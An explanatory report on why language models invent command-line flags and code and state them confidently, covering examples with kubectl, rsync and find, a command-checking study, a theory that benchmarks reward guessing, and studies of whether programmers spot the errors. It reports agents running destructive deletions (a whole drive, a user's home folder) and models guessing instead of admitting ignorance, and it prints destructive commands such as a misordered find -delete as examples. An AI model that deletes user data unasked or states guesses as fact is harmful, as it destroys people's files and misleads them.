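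Part of that explanation was true, since flags that start with `-Z` are unstable and work only in nightly builds. The ordinary compiler rejects all of them with a message that the option `Z` is only accepted on the nightly compiler. A user who tried the command would therefore get an error that seemed to confirm the model's explanation. They would have to install the nightly build and try again to get an error that the flag was unknown.

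Some flags are real but belong to another tool. This command lists running containers, and comes from the documentation by Docker:

`docker ps --filter status=running`

Kubernetes runs containers across many computers, and groups them into units called pods. Its command-line tool is `kubectl`, so someone who knows Docker might expect this to work:

`kubectl get pods --filter status=running`

It doesn't, because the option list in Kubernetes' *kubectl get* has no `--filter`. The correct command, given in Kubernetes' *kubectl Quick Reference*, is:

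`kubectl get pods --field-selector=status.phase=Running`

A careless repair could make the answer worse. `kubectl get` also has a `--selector` flag, which filters pods by their labels, the tags that users attach to them. Replacing `--filter` with `--selector` gives a valid command that looks for pods labelled `status=running`. If no pods have that label, the list comes back empty, and the user may conclude that nothing is running.

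A flag can also be right for one version of a tool and wrong for another. The program `rsync` copies files between folders or computers, and its Linux manual, *rsync(1)*, gives this example:

`rsync -a --info=progress2 src/ dest/`

The `--info` flag, added in rsync 3.1.0, controls which messages rsync prints. According to RsyncUI's *Latest version of rsync*, macOS Sonoma still came with version 2.6.9, from 2006, and the next two releases, Sequoia and Tahoe, use openrsync, a different program. The January 2025 manual for the openrsync in macOS 15.2, *OPENRSYNC(1)*, doesn't list `--info`. Someone who copies the Linux example on one of these Macs should get an error.

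The version number can also mislead Mac users. In the Apple forum thread *rsync doesn't support --log-file in Sequoia 15.4* (2025), a user reported that rsync no longer supported the `--log-file` flag, which records what rsync does. The user noted that `rsync --version` still described the program as "rsync version 2.6.9 compatible" and disputed that description. A model that relied on it could recommend flags that the old rsync had and the new one lacks.

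A flag can behave differently in two versions of a tool without causing an error. In the Linux manual for rsync, `--del` removes surplus files from the destination during the transfer. In the manual for openrsync, the Mac version, it means the same as `--delete`, which removes them before the transfer begins. The result is normally the same, but if the connection drops halfway, the Mac may already have deleted files that the Linux machine would still have.

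Finally, a command can be valid and do the wrong thing. `find` searches a folder and everything inside it, and can delete what it finds. These two commands contain the same words in a different order:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -delete`

`find . -delete -name "*.tmp"`

The dot is the current folder, and `"*.tmp"` matches any name ending in `.tmp`. For each file, `find` reads the rest of the command from left to right. The first command tests the name and goes on to `-delete` only if it matches. The second deletes the file before testing its name. GNU, the project behind the version of `find` on most Linux systems, warns that putting `-delete` first makes `find` try to delete everything below the starting point. That includes folders. `find` can only delete empty ones, but `-delete` makes it process a folder's contents before the folder itself.

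Like the lone backslash that sent Antigravity's deletion to the whole drive, this is an ordinary error, since moving one word fixes it.

### Althoubi's three checks

Althoubi built a program that checks a command before an agent runs it. It first checks whether the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) can parse the command's quotes, brackets and other punctuation. It then checks whether the program named in the command exists on that computer, and whether each flag appears in that program's help text or manual. After the first use of a tool, the whole check typically takes about 2.5 milliseconds, and it doesn't need a language model.

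The test used 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from tldr, a volunteer-maintained collection of short examples. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by mutation (changing valid commands to break them). A quarter of these mutated commands named a nonexistent program, a quarter had broken syntax, a quarter had an invalid long flag (such as `--filter`), and a quarter had an invalid short flag (such as `-f`).

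| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Command parses and program exists | 50.0% | 0% |
| Both of these, plus long flags only | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |

All 198 false alarms in the full check came from real flags that the checker had failed to find in the help text. They were spread over 95 tools, so correcting the entries for a few popular programs wouldn't solve the problem. Althoubi mentions `grep --colour`, a British spelling that `grep` accepts but a checker could easily miss. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only if it doesn't parse or its program is missing, and warning about doubtful flags.

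The catch rates are less informative than they seem because the checker and the tests that confirmed the commands were invalid used the same shell parser, the same program lookup and flags extracted from the same help pages. The checker was therefore almost certain to catch every missing program and every syntax error, although Althoubi describes the tests as independent of it. These mistakes made up half of the invalid commands only because Althoubi gave each type of mistake an equal share. The checker caught 91.6% of invalid flags, close to the 91.1% of tools whose help text it could read. When it found no flags in the help text, it let the command through.

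Althoubi also tried ignoring flags with one dash and several letters, because help pages often don't make clear whether these are one flag or several short ones run together. False alarms fell to 7.0%, and the checker caught as many invalid commands as before. But it couldn't have caught fewer, because none of the invalid flags in the test had this form. `-Zsecure-runtime` has this form, so this version would have accepted it.

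### If 5% of commands are invalid

In Althoubi's test, 97.5% of the full check's alarms were correct, mainly because four in five of the commands were invalid. That share is far higher than anyone would expect from a useful assistant.

Suppose instead that an agent writes 1,000 commands and 5% of them are invalid. The full check catches 95.8% of the 50 invalid commands, or about 48. It also flags 10.0% of the 950 valid ones, which is 95. The share of alarms that are right is therefore:

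48 ÷ (48 + 95) ≈ 0.34

When 5% of the commands are invalid, only about a third of the alarms are right, even though the checker is as good as before. If 1% were invalid, the share would fall to about 9%. The version with fewer false alarms does a little better, with 42% of its alarms right at the 5% rate.

The checker would still be useful to an agent, which can respond to a false alarm by reading the manual or trying another command. And only about two of the 857 commands that pass would be invalid. But a person who sees two false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them, much as the Antigravity user got used to granting permissions. A beginner might instead believe a false alarm about a flag and discard a correct command.

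### No measured rate of invalid flags

The 5% is an assumption. A search for a measured rate of invalid flags in models' commands found none, although one may exist.

Althoubi tried the checker on 42 commands that a Claude model had written, and all 42 were valid. With so few commands, the true rate of invalid ones could be as high as about 7%. Althoubi didn't record which Claude model wrote them, so the result can't be tied to a date.

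Haque and colleagues counted the invented packages in install commands, but not the flags. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) tested how well models turn English requests into commands for Bash, a common shell. They ran the model's command and a correct one, then had a language model compare the outputs. This better tests whether the user gets what they asked for, but a failure could come from an invalid flag, a wrong folder or a misunderstood request.

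Researchers could measure the rate fairly easily by collecting commands from real agent sessions, running them through a checker like Althoubi's and looking up the flagged ones by hand. Althoubi names a study of several models' real sessions as the next step. Such a study would need to record each tool's version, or it would count as wrong some commands that were right on the user's computer.

### Commands that pass every check

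The table shows which of Althoubi's checks should catch each kind of mistake. Althoubi didn't test these examples, so the table is inferred from how the checks work.

| Mistake | Example | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent program | `docker-ps` | Program exists |
| Nonexistent flag | `rustc -Zsecure-runtime main.rs` | Flag in help text |
| Flag from another tool | `kubectl get pods --filter status=running` | Flag in help text |
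| Flag from another version | `rsync -a --info=progress2 src/ dest/` on macOS 15.2 | Flag in help text |
| Valid command, wrong effect | `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"` | None |

The destructive `find` command has matching quotation marks, so it parses. `find` is on almost every Linux and Mac computer, and its manual lists both `-delete` and `-name`. The checker looks up each flag separately and ignores the order, so it can't distinguish this command from the safe one. Adding a rule about `-delete` would fix this example but not the general problem, because a user may want to empty the folder, and the checker receives only the command, not the user's request. Althoubi acknowledges that the checker can't catch valid commands with harmful effects.

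A flag check can also miss a flag borrowed from another tool if both tools use the same letter. In `docker ps`, `-f` is short for `--filter`, but in `kubectl get` it is short for `--filename`. A command with `-f status=running` would pass the check for either tool, although `kubectl` would treat `status=running` as a filename.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *False Friends in the Shell* that models write valid commands with the wrong effect. They studied emoticons, which are faces and other signs of mood typed with ordinary punctuation. In their opening example, a user asks an agent running GPT-4.1-mini to create a folder called `tmp` and run some tests. The user then tells it to delete the folder, ending the message with a tilde (`~`) to sound relaxed. In a shell, a tilde stands for the user's home folder, which usually contains all their documents. The agent responds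 with a command that deletes the home folder and everything in it.

For the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote prompts about code in Bash, Python, JavaScript and SQL. The researchers used a program to add emoticons to the prompts, then gave each of the 3,757 resulting test cases to six models five times. On average, 38.6% of the responses didn't do the same thing as the reference answer. A syntax check would have missed more than 90% of these, because their code was valid. An AI judge found that the code in about half of the valid but wrong responses would do more damage than the correct answer, for example by deleting other files. The models asked what the user meant, or otherwise declined to answer, in 0.4% of responses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 80% of those.

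The 38.6% confusion rate reported by Jiang and colleagues is an unreliable estimate of how often emoticons mislead models. They selected emoticons that look like code, and told Claude Sonnet to leave gaps in the requests where a model might take the emoticon for a file or folder. They also counted every mismatch with the reference answer as confusion, whether or not the emoticon had caused it. A vague request such as "delete the directory" might produce mismatches without any emoticon.

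One result from Jiang and colleagues makes it more likely that many of the mistakes have a cause other than confusing emoticons with code. When they told the models that the user liked emoticons and warned them not to confuse emoticons with code, the rate of these mistakes barely changed for most models. It fell from 39.2% to 38.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and rose from 49.0% to 52.6% for GLM-4.6. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the confusion is deeply rooted, but the warning would also do little if many of the mistakes had another cause.

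Emoticons are probably a minor problem in practice. The same researchers surveyed 60 developers and found that 14 had used them when asking a model for code, and only two did so every day. It matters more here that most of the wrong answers were valid code, which is true whether the emoticon or the vague request caused the errors. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may ask for clarification more often.

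Changing how an agent gives its instructions can turn some silent mistakes into reported errors. Althoubi also tested 640 edits to Python files. When the text had shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers changed the wrong lines without an error 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never did, because the editing tool stopped if it couldn't find the quoted text or found it in more than one place. When the tool accepted the first match instead of stopping, 2% of these edits silently changed the wrong place.

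### Checking a command before running it

Running a command is a reasonable way to test it if the command only displays information. If `kubectl get pods --filter status=running` fails, nothing is lost. Commands that delete, move or overwrite files need checking first.

`type rsync` shows which program the shell will run, and `rsync --version` prints its version, although on a Mac that may be less informative than it looks. After checking the program, the user can look up every flag in the documentation on the same computer, with `man rsync` or `kubectl get --help`. The help must be for the right subcommand. The Linux manual for rsync lists more than 100 options, but typing `/--info` while reading it jumps to the first mention of that flag.

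The flag has to appear in the tool's help text, and its description there has to match the model's explanation. Asking the same model to explain the command is a weak substitute for this check, as the troubleshooting table for `-Zsecure-runtime` shows. Pasting the help text into the chat and asking for a command that uses it is better, since documentation also helped models with Python functions.

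A flag listed in the local manual can still fail. When rsync copies files to another computer, that computer runs rsync too, and an older version there may reject `--info` even though the user's version accepts it.

The part of the command that says what it will act on deserves the most attention. Putting `echo` in front of a simple command makes the shell print it instead of running it, with symbols such as `~` and `*` replaced by what they stand for. For a user called Ana on Linux, `echo rm -r ~` would print something like this:

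`rm -r /home/ana`

`rm -r` deletes a folder and its contents, so Ana can now see that the command would delete her home folder. This trick isn't safe for commands that contain symbols such as `>`, `;` or `&&`, because the shell still acts on those and could overwrite a file or run the second half of the command.

Many tools also offer a trial run. For `find`, GNU recommends using `-print`, which lists files, before switching to `-delete`. The replacement has to go in the same position:

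`find . -print -name "*.tmp"`

This lists every file in the folder instead of only the `.tmp` files, which shows that the original command would have deleted them all. GNU also advises adding `-depth` to the trial run, because `-delete` turns on `-depth` automatically, and `-depth` disables `-prune`, the option that makes `find` skip a folder. Without `-depth`, the trial could leave out files that the real run would delete.

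In rsync, the flag for a trial run is `--dry-run` or `-n`, and both the Linux and Mac versions have it. On a Mac it is mainly useful with `-v`, which makes rsync list the files. But `-n` doesn't mean a trial run in every tool. In `docker ps`, it sets how many of the most recently created containers to show. Users therefore also need to look up the flag that is supposed to make a command safe. If a tool has no trial mode, they can try the command on a copy of the folder.

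## Theory of why models guess and sound sure

### One token at a time

A language model writes a command that fails, such as `kubectl get pods --filter status=running`, by the same process it uses to write one that works. It handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It calculates a probability for each possible next token based on the conversation so far. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

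Suppose a model has written `kubectl get pods --` so far. The `kubectl` commands in its training text make `field-selector` and `selector` likely continuations, but that text also contains many `docker ps --filter` commands, and other tools use `--filter` for similar jobs. The model might give `field` a probability of 40%, `filter` 30% and `selector` 20% (the figures are made up). It calculates these probabilities without looking up which flags `kubectl` accepts, so a name that fits the usual pattern scores well whether or not it exists. Relying on patterns also lets models write correct commands that they have never seen.

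If the software picks `filter`, the model has to continue from there. Both `status=running` and a sentence explaining that the flag limits the list to running pods are now likely to follow. The explanation probably sounds sure because manuals and tutorials sound sure when they state what a flag does, and people who don't know a flag rarely write a page about it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors come from fitting a model to a large body of text, and that guessing persists because tests reward it. Writing one token at a time describes how the mistake comes about, but they argue it isn't the underlying cause, because people also produce one word at a time. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates.

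### Facts that appear once

Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict text from a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every statement in the collection were true.

The proof uses the model as a judge of statements. If the model gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, the judge calls it valid, and otherwise an error. For a test made up half of true statements and half of false ones, the result is roughly:

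share of generated answers that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

A judge that can only guess at random is wrong half the time, so the matching model would be wrong nearly always. The full formula subtracts two corrections. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The second is small when the model's probabilities match its training text, which pretraining encourages.

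Judging whether an answer is correct is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern, so you can't work out one person's from another's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

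The facts a model has seen only once help predict its errors because they indicate how many facts it has not seen. Similarly, if 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

Many pages explain `git commit -m`, but a flag of a little-used tool may appear only in the tool's manual, or nowhere in the training text. The theory therefore predicts more invention for rarely documented flags, but not an exact rate, partly because flags aren't fully arbitrary. A model can often guess correctly that a tool has `--verbose`, but it can't infer from a pattern that `-n` means a trial run in rsync and a number of containers in Docker. The bound is also weaker with less training data. One of its corrections takes about 12 percentage points off the 20% with a million training examples,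 but only half a point with a billion. The bound gives no minimum for yes/no questions, such as whether rsync has `--info`, because they have only one wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues handle those with a separate result.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

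### Why guessing pays

The further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead, because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Take a flag that has a 30% chance of being right. The average score for giving it is:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

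When a test scores "I don't know" as 0, the same as a wrong answer, guessing gives a higher expected score even if the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guessed would therefore rank higher than one that sometimes said "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software and checks whether the repair passes a set of tests.

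They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1−t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For the flag with a 30% chance:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for giving the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
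| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Programmers can use the formula in reverse to calculate how likely an answer must be to be right before it is worth trying. If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a right one does good, the chance must exceed w/(1+w). A wrong flag in a command that lists pods wastes a few seconds. If that is a tenth of the time the right flag would save, any guess with more than a 9% chance is worth trying. If a wrong deletion does 100 times as much harm as the right one does good, the chance must exceed 99%, so no single threshold suits both commands. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the task and the user.

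### Where the theory is weak

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests create an incentive to guess. They show that guessing raises scores, which is hard to dispute, but they offer no experiment in which developers trained one model with the penalty and another without it. It is therefore unknown how much of the guessing in today's models comes from tests.

Another difficulty is how the theory defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, has no notion of truth. It counts as a fact whatever the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia. By that definition, a model that correctly worked out an undocumented flag would also have hallucinated. The 2025 version instead sorts answers into valid ones and errors. It still assumes error-free training text, although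 the 2025 paper says that mistakes in real text should make models worse.

In the theory, an answer's correctness also depends only on the question and the reply, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. This is a problem for programming questions because, for example, `rsync -a --info=progress2` works on many Linux machines but not on a Mac with openrsync, and the user may not have said which they have.

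Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search fails, a guess can still earn points on a test that gives none for "I don't know".

### Rarely used functions and their documentation

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tests the prediction about rare facts fairly directly in code. The researchers wrote 622 short Python tasks, each of which needed a particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt included the imports and a comment describing what the function should do, and stopped just before the call. The researchers then counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a huge collection of public code.

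They checked each call against a dummy function with the same parameters and counted it as valid if it fitted. This catches invented names and parameters but not wrong values, such as the wrong folder name.

| Model | More than 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |

GPT-4o solved 90% of the exercises in HumanEval, so its good score on general programming didn't predict its performance on rare functions. Rare functions might also be harder to call, but Jain and colleagues chose functions of varied complexity in each group to limit this effect. The result fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the rare group includes functions that appear more than once, and GPT-4o's training data may differ from The Stack.

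These models are no longer in use, but newer ones show the same pattern. In the 2026 tests by Spira and colleagues, models without web search did far worse on recent repositories than on famous old ones.

Documentation helps most with the functions a model has learned least about. Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B the documentation for the right function and varied how much of it the prompt included. Without documentation, 42% of its calls were valid. The function's name alone raised this to 53%, and a description of its purpose did no better. The name with a list of required and optional parameters raised it to 87%, using about 53 tokens. The full documentation took 685 tokens and reached 89%. A programmer in a hurry can therefore get most of the benefit by pasting only the line that lists a function's parameters.

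The line of documentation has to be for the right function, though. When the search tool found the right page only half the time, StarCoder2-3B's valid calls to common functions fell from 84% to 67%. The search had to be right more than 80% of the time before documentation stopped lowering this rate. Documentation raised GPT-4o's score on rare functions from 39% to 48%, but an imperfect search could lower its score on common ones by 39 points. Jain and colleagues got better results by looking up documentation only when the model named a function that wasn't in the index or when its probabilities were low, which raised GPT-4o's overall score by 8.2 points.

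Newer models still benefit from documentation, as the 2026 tests by Cipollone and colleagues showed.

### Does confidence match correctness?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

At least two things can be compared with correctness: the model's internal probabilities and the words in its answer. The probabilities carry some information, since they have been useful for deciding when to fetch documentation. But they can mislead in both directions. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024), which examines code completion, whole functions and repairs, describes known buggy code to which a model gave a high probability and correct code to which it gave a low one. We would expect both from the token-by-token account. A common bug gets a high probability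 because its text is common. If there are ten correct ways to write a line, the probability is split among them, so each gets a low one.

Further training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the probabilities the pretrained model gave its answers closely matched how often they were right. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, the match was poorer. GPT-4 is old, and choosing between four letters is much simpler than writing code, so the charts don't show that this happens in every model.

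The wording of answers is a worse guide to whether they are correct. Most of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues found came without a warning, yet when Spracklen and colleagues asked models about invented package names, the models could often recognise them as invented. A model can evidently contain some information about whether a name is real and still write an answer that doesn't reflect that information.

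### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly with a test that asks for short facts in six fields, including software engineering, law and health (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models have no tools and are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

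The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. It therefore measures guessing, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the answers are wrong. "Hallucination" also has a different meaning here than it does for code, since a wrong version number counts even if that version exists.

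Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in late October 2026 at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The published figures are enough to try out the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and Carbon 58%. For Opus 5.5, the guessing rate and the net score of 48 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) imply about 65%. Per 1,000 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

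| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 174 | 479 | −913 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 534 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 459 | 291 |

Opus 5.5 scores highest if wrong answers lose no points, Carbon if they lose one point each, and Argon if they lose nine. The best model therefore depends on the scoring rule, which is why Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the rule they use. The last column is a little unfair, because nobody told the models that a wrong answer would lose nine points, and with that warning they might have declined more questions.

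Rates also change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra lowered OpenAI's rate on the older version of the test from 92% to 51%, with slightly better accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. These swings suggest that guessing depends a good deal on how a company trains its models, not only on what the models know.

Some of the incentives have also started to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 5% of its overall index on not guessing and 10% on accuracy in this test. The coding tests make up 25%. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is pass or fail, so an agent that stops and reports that it can't finish the task scores the same as one that falsely claims success.

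All of these rates cover the six fields together. Artificial Analysis charts software engineering separately, by programming language, but those charts compare models' net scores, not their rates of guessing. The software questions are still close to this report's subject. One asks which `-X` option of Python's standard interpreter does the same as setting `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX`, and another asks which version of NumPy first accepted an empty list for a certain parameter.

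Questions like these test recall of facts, not coding. A model could fail them and still write good programs, and an agent could find the `-X` option in the documentation, but only if it looks. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that know little but recognise this may suit work with tools, because they can search for the answer instead. Their example from 2025 is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered 16% of the questions correctly but guessed on only 26% of the rest.

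## Experiments on whether people notice the errors

A confident wrong answer does much less harm if the reader spots the mistake. Kabir and colleagues found errors in about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions, and also tested whether programmers would notice the errors.

The participants were seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. They had 20 minutes each to work through up to eight Stack Overflow questions. Every question came with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person, in random order and in the same layout. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions. The participants rated both answers, chose the one they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could search the web and run code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question. All of them tried out at least part of one answer.

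The participants rated 56 pairs of answers in total. They failed to notice that an answer was wrong 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. About 63% of all the ChatGPT answers in the test were incorrect, so they would have preferred wrong ones about that often if they had chosen without regard to accuracy. The participants weren't necessarily drawn to wrong answers, but the mistakes didn't put them off.

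Participants also guessed correctly which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, often from its formal style or length. They therefore missed some mistakes in answers they already believed a machine had written.

In interviews afterwards, six of the 12 participants blamed their lack of expertise for the errors they had missed. Yet Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between how well people knew a topic and how often they overlooked errors in it. The study could reliably detect only a large gap. If half of the 56 ratings came from people who knew the topic well, the gap would have had to be about 35 percentage points, such as 22% of errors missed against 57%. Participants could also skip questions on unfamiliar topics, which probably removed the people most likely to miss errors.

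The 39% is uncertain too. Even if all 56 ratings had been independent judgments of wrong answers, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. They came from only 12 people and a handful of questions, so the real margin is wider.

### Confident wording

Seven of the 12 participants said ChatGPT's logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Kabir and colleagues ran a word-counting program on ChatGPT's and people's answers to another 2,000 questions to see how the writing differed.

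ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher than human answers on "clout", a measure of confident or influential wording. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 10% rarer, and fillers such as "I mean" and "you know" were 83% rarer. Words of certainty such as "always" were not significantly more or less common. ChatGPT may therefore have sounded sure mainly because it used fewer phrases that signal doubt, such as "I guess". The human answers contained more language about risk, which Kabir and colleagues take as a sign that people warn more often about side effects.

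The answers came from GPT-3.5, and newer models may write differently. Word counts also can't show that the tone caused anyone to miss an error. Testing that would require giving some people a wrong answer in a confident tone and others the same answer with hedges, and none of the experiments described here did this.

### Beginners reading generated code

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 university students who had taken one introductory programming course. One problem asks for a function that reverses the letters of each word in a list and then sorts the list. For "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". One version, written by the model Code Llama, reverses the letters, sorts the words and then reverses the letters again, so it returns "dog" and "cat".

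The students first read a description of the problem and predicted what the function should return for three inputs. They then read the code and predicted what it would really return. Half of the code was wrong, and the researchers reminded the students that it might be.

The 32 students did five tasks each. They predicted all three outputs of the code correctly in only 52 of the 160 tasks (32.5%), although they had understood the description in 95. Twenty-nine students gave the output that the code should have produced, instead of its actual output, at least once. Answering this way would have improved their scores on correct code, because the intended output would have been right even if they had ignored the code.

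Half of the students reported cases where they sensed that something was wrong but couldn't work out what the code would do. Many had never seen notation such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Besides accepting bad code, beginners can reject good code. One student saw a function that calls itself, a standard technique, and concluded that it would produce only errors.

Telling beginners that the code is wrong doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) recruited 120 students from three institutions who had taken one programming course, and gave each student eight problems at that level. The students looked at examples of inputs and outputs and described the function in words. A model wrote the code, and the system tested it and told them whether it worked, so they didn't have to check it themselves.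 If it didn't work, they could reword the description and try again. According to Zi and colleagues, the average final success rate was only 57%.

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first C++ course solve one problem with both ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types. The program had to read a series of numbers and report whether more were positive or negative. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked.

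Twenty of the 21 students finished within the 35-minute limit. But ten had difficulty, and they accepted 34% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 25% for the others. In one case, Copilot suggested a line that added each number to a running total. The task didn't require a total, and the variable in that line didn't exist, but the student created the variable and continued.

Another student misread the task and started writing a program to count odd and even numbers. Copilot filled in most of it. When the results came out wrong, the student asked ChatGPT why and learned that some variables had no starting value. This was a real fault, but after the fix the program still solved the wrong problem. The student noticed the misunderstanding after several more attempts and then finished in three minutes.

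The students could see from an automatic grader whether their program worked, so the high completion rate doesn't mean that they would have caught these mistakes alone. All of them had AI help, so the study can't show how much of the trouble the tools caused. Several of the difficulties had appeared in an earlier study of the same task, before such tools were common. But Prather and colleagues found that struggling students often thought they had done better than they had. One said afterwards that ChatGPT had helped to "validate" their own ideas, although it had supplied the solution.

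### Checking an analysis without seeing the code

Many people who use generated code never see it. They ask a chatbot to analyse a spreadsheet, and it writes a program, runs it and describes the result. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether people with no professional programming experience can find mistakes in these descriptions.

The researchers recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data in their jobs. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a made-up television company. Llama 3.1 had written the code and the explanations, and the researchers corrected the explanations wherever they didn't match the code. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants were paid $8, and the three who did best would receive another $6.

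One request was to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tried only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. Most participants missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, though noticing this takes some knowledge of marketing and none of programming. Nobody objected that a plan to maximise sales never considered spending more than the company had in the past. One participant wrongly complained that the AI should have used more data to test a model than to train it.

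Participants were better at finding a wrong step than a missing one. There were only ten of them, so the exact rates are unreliable. The conditions were favourable because they had a warning, a financial incentive and an accurate description of what the program did, and an ordinary user may have none of these.

### Experienced programmers

Programming experience seems to do little to help people notice the errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true and raises an error if it isn't. Programmers can use assertions to check a function, but a wrong assertion makes the check faulty.

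One function in the experiment returns the items that two lists share, in order and without repeats. GPT models had generated this assertion for it, in which `ret` is the function's result:

`assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The function correctly returns a single 1. The assertion counts both copies of 1 in the first list and requires two in the result, so it rejects a correct result. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

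Across 26 functions, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they weren't guessing at random. But they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether their judgments were right or wrong. Neither programming experience nor experience with writing assertions predicted their accuracy.

Not every function fitted this pattern. For one that checks whether brackets match, 82% spotted the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one. Kaufman and colleagues had designed the experiment to test the effect of comments, so they did not expect the gap between correct and incorrect assertions. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the experiment would be worth repeating with assertions from newer models.

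### Working code and false confidence

The best-known experiment on confidence, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), is now mostly of historical interest. In it, 33 people had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and another 14 worked without it. Most participants were students, and they had up to two hours for short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C.

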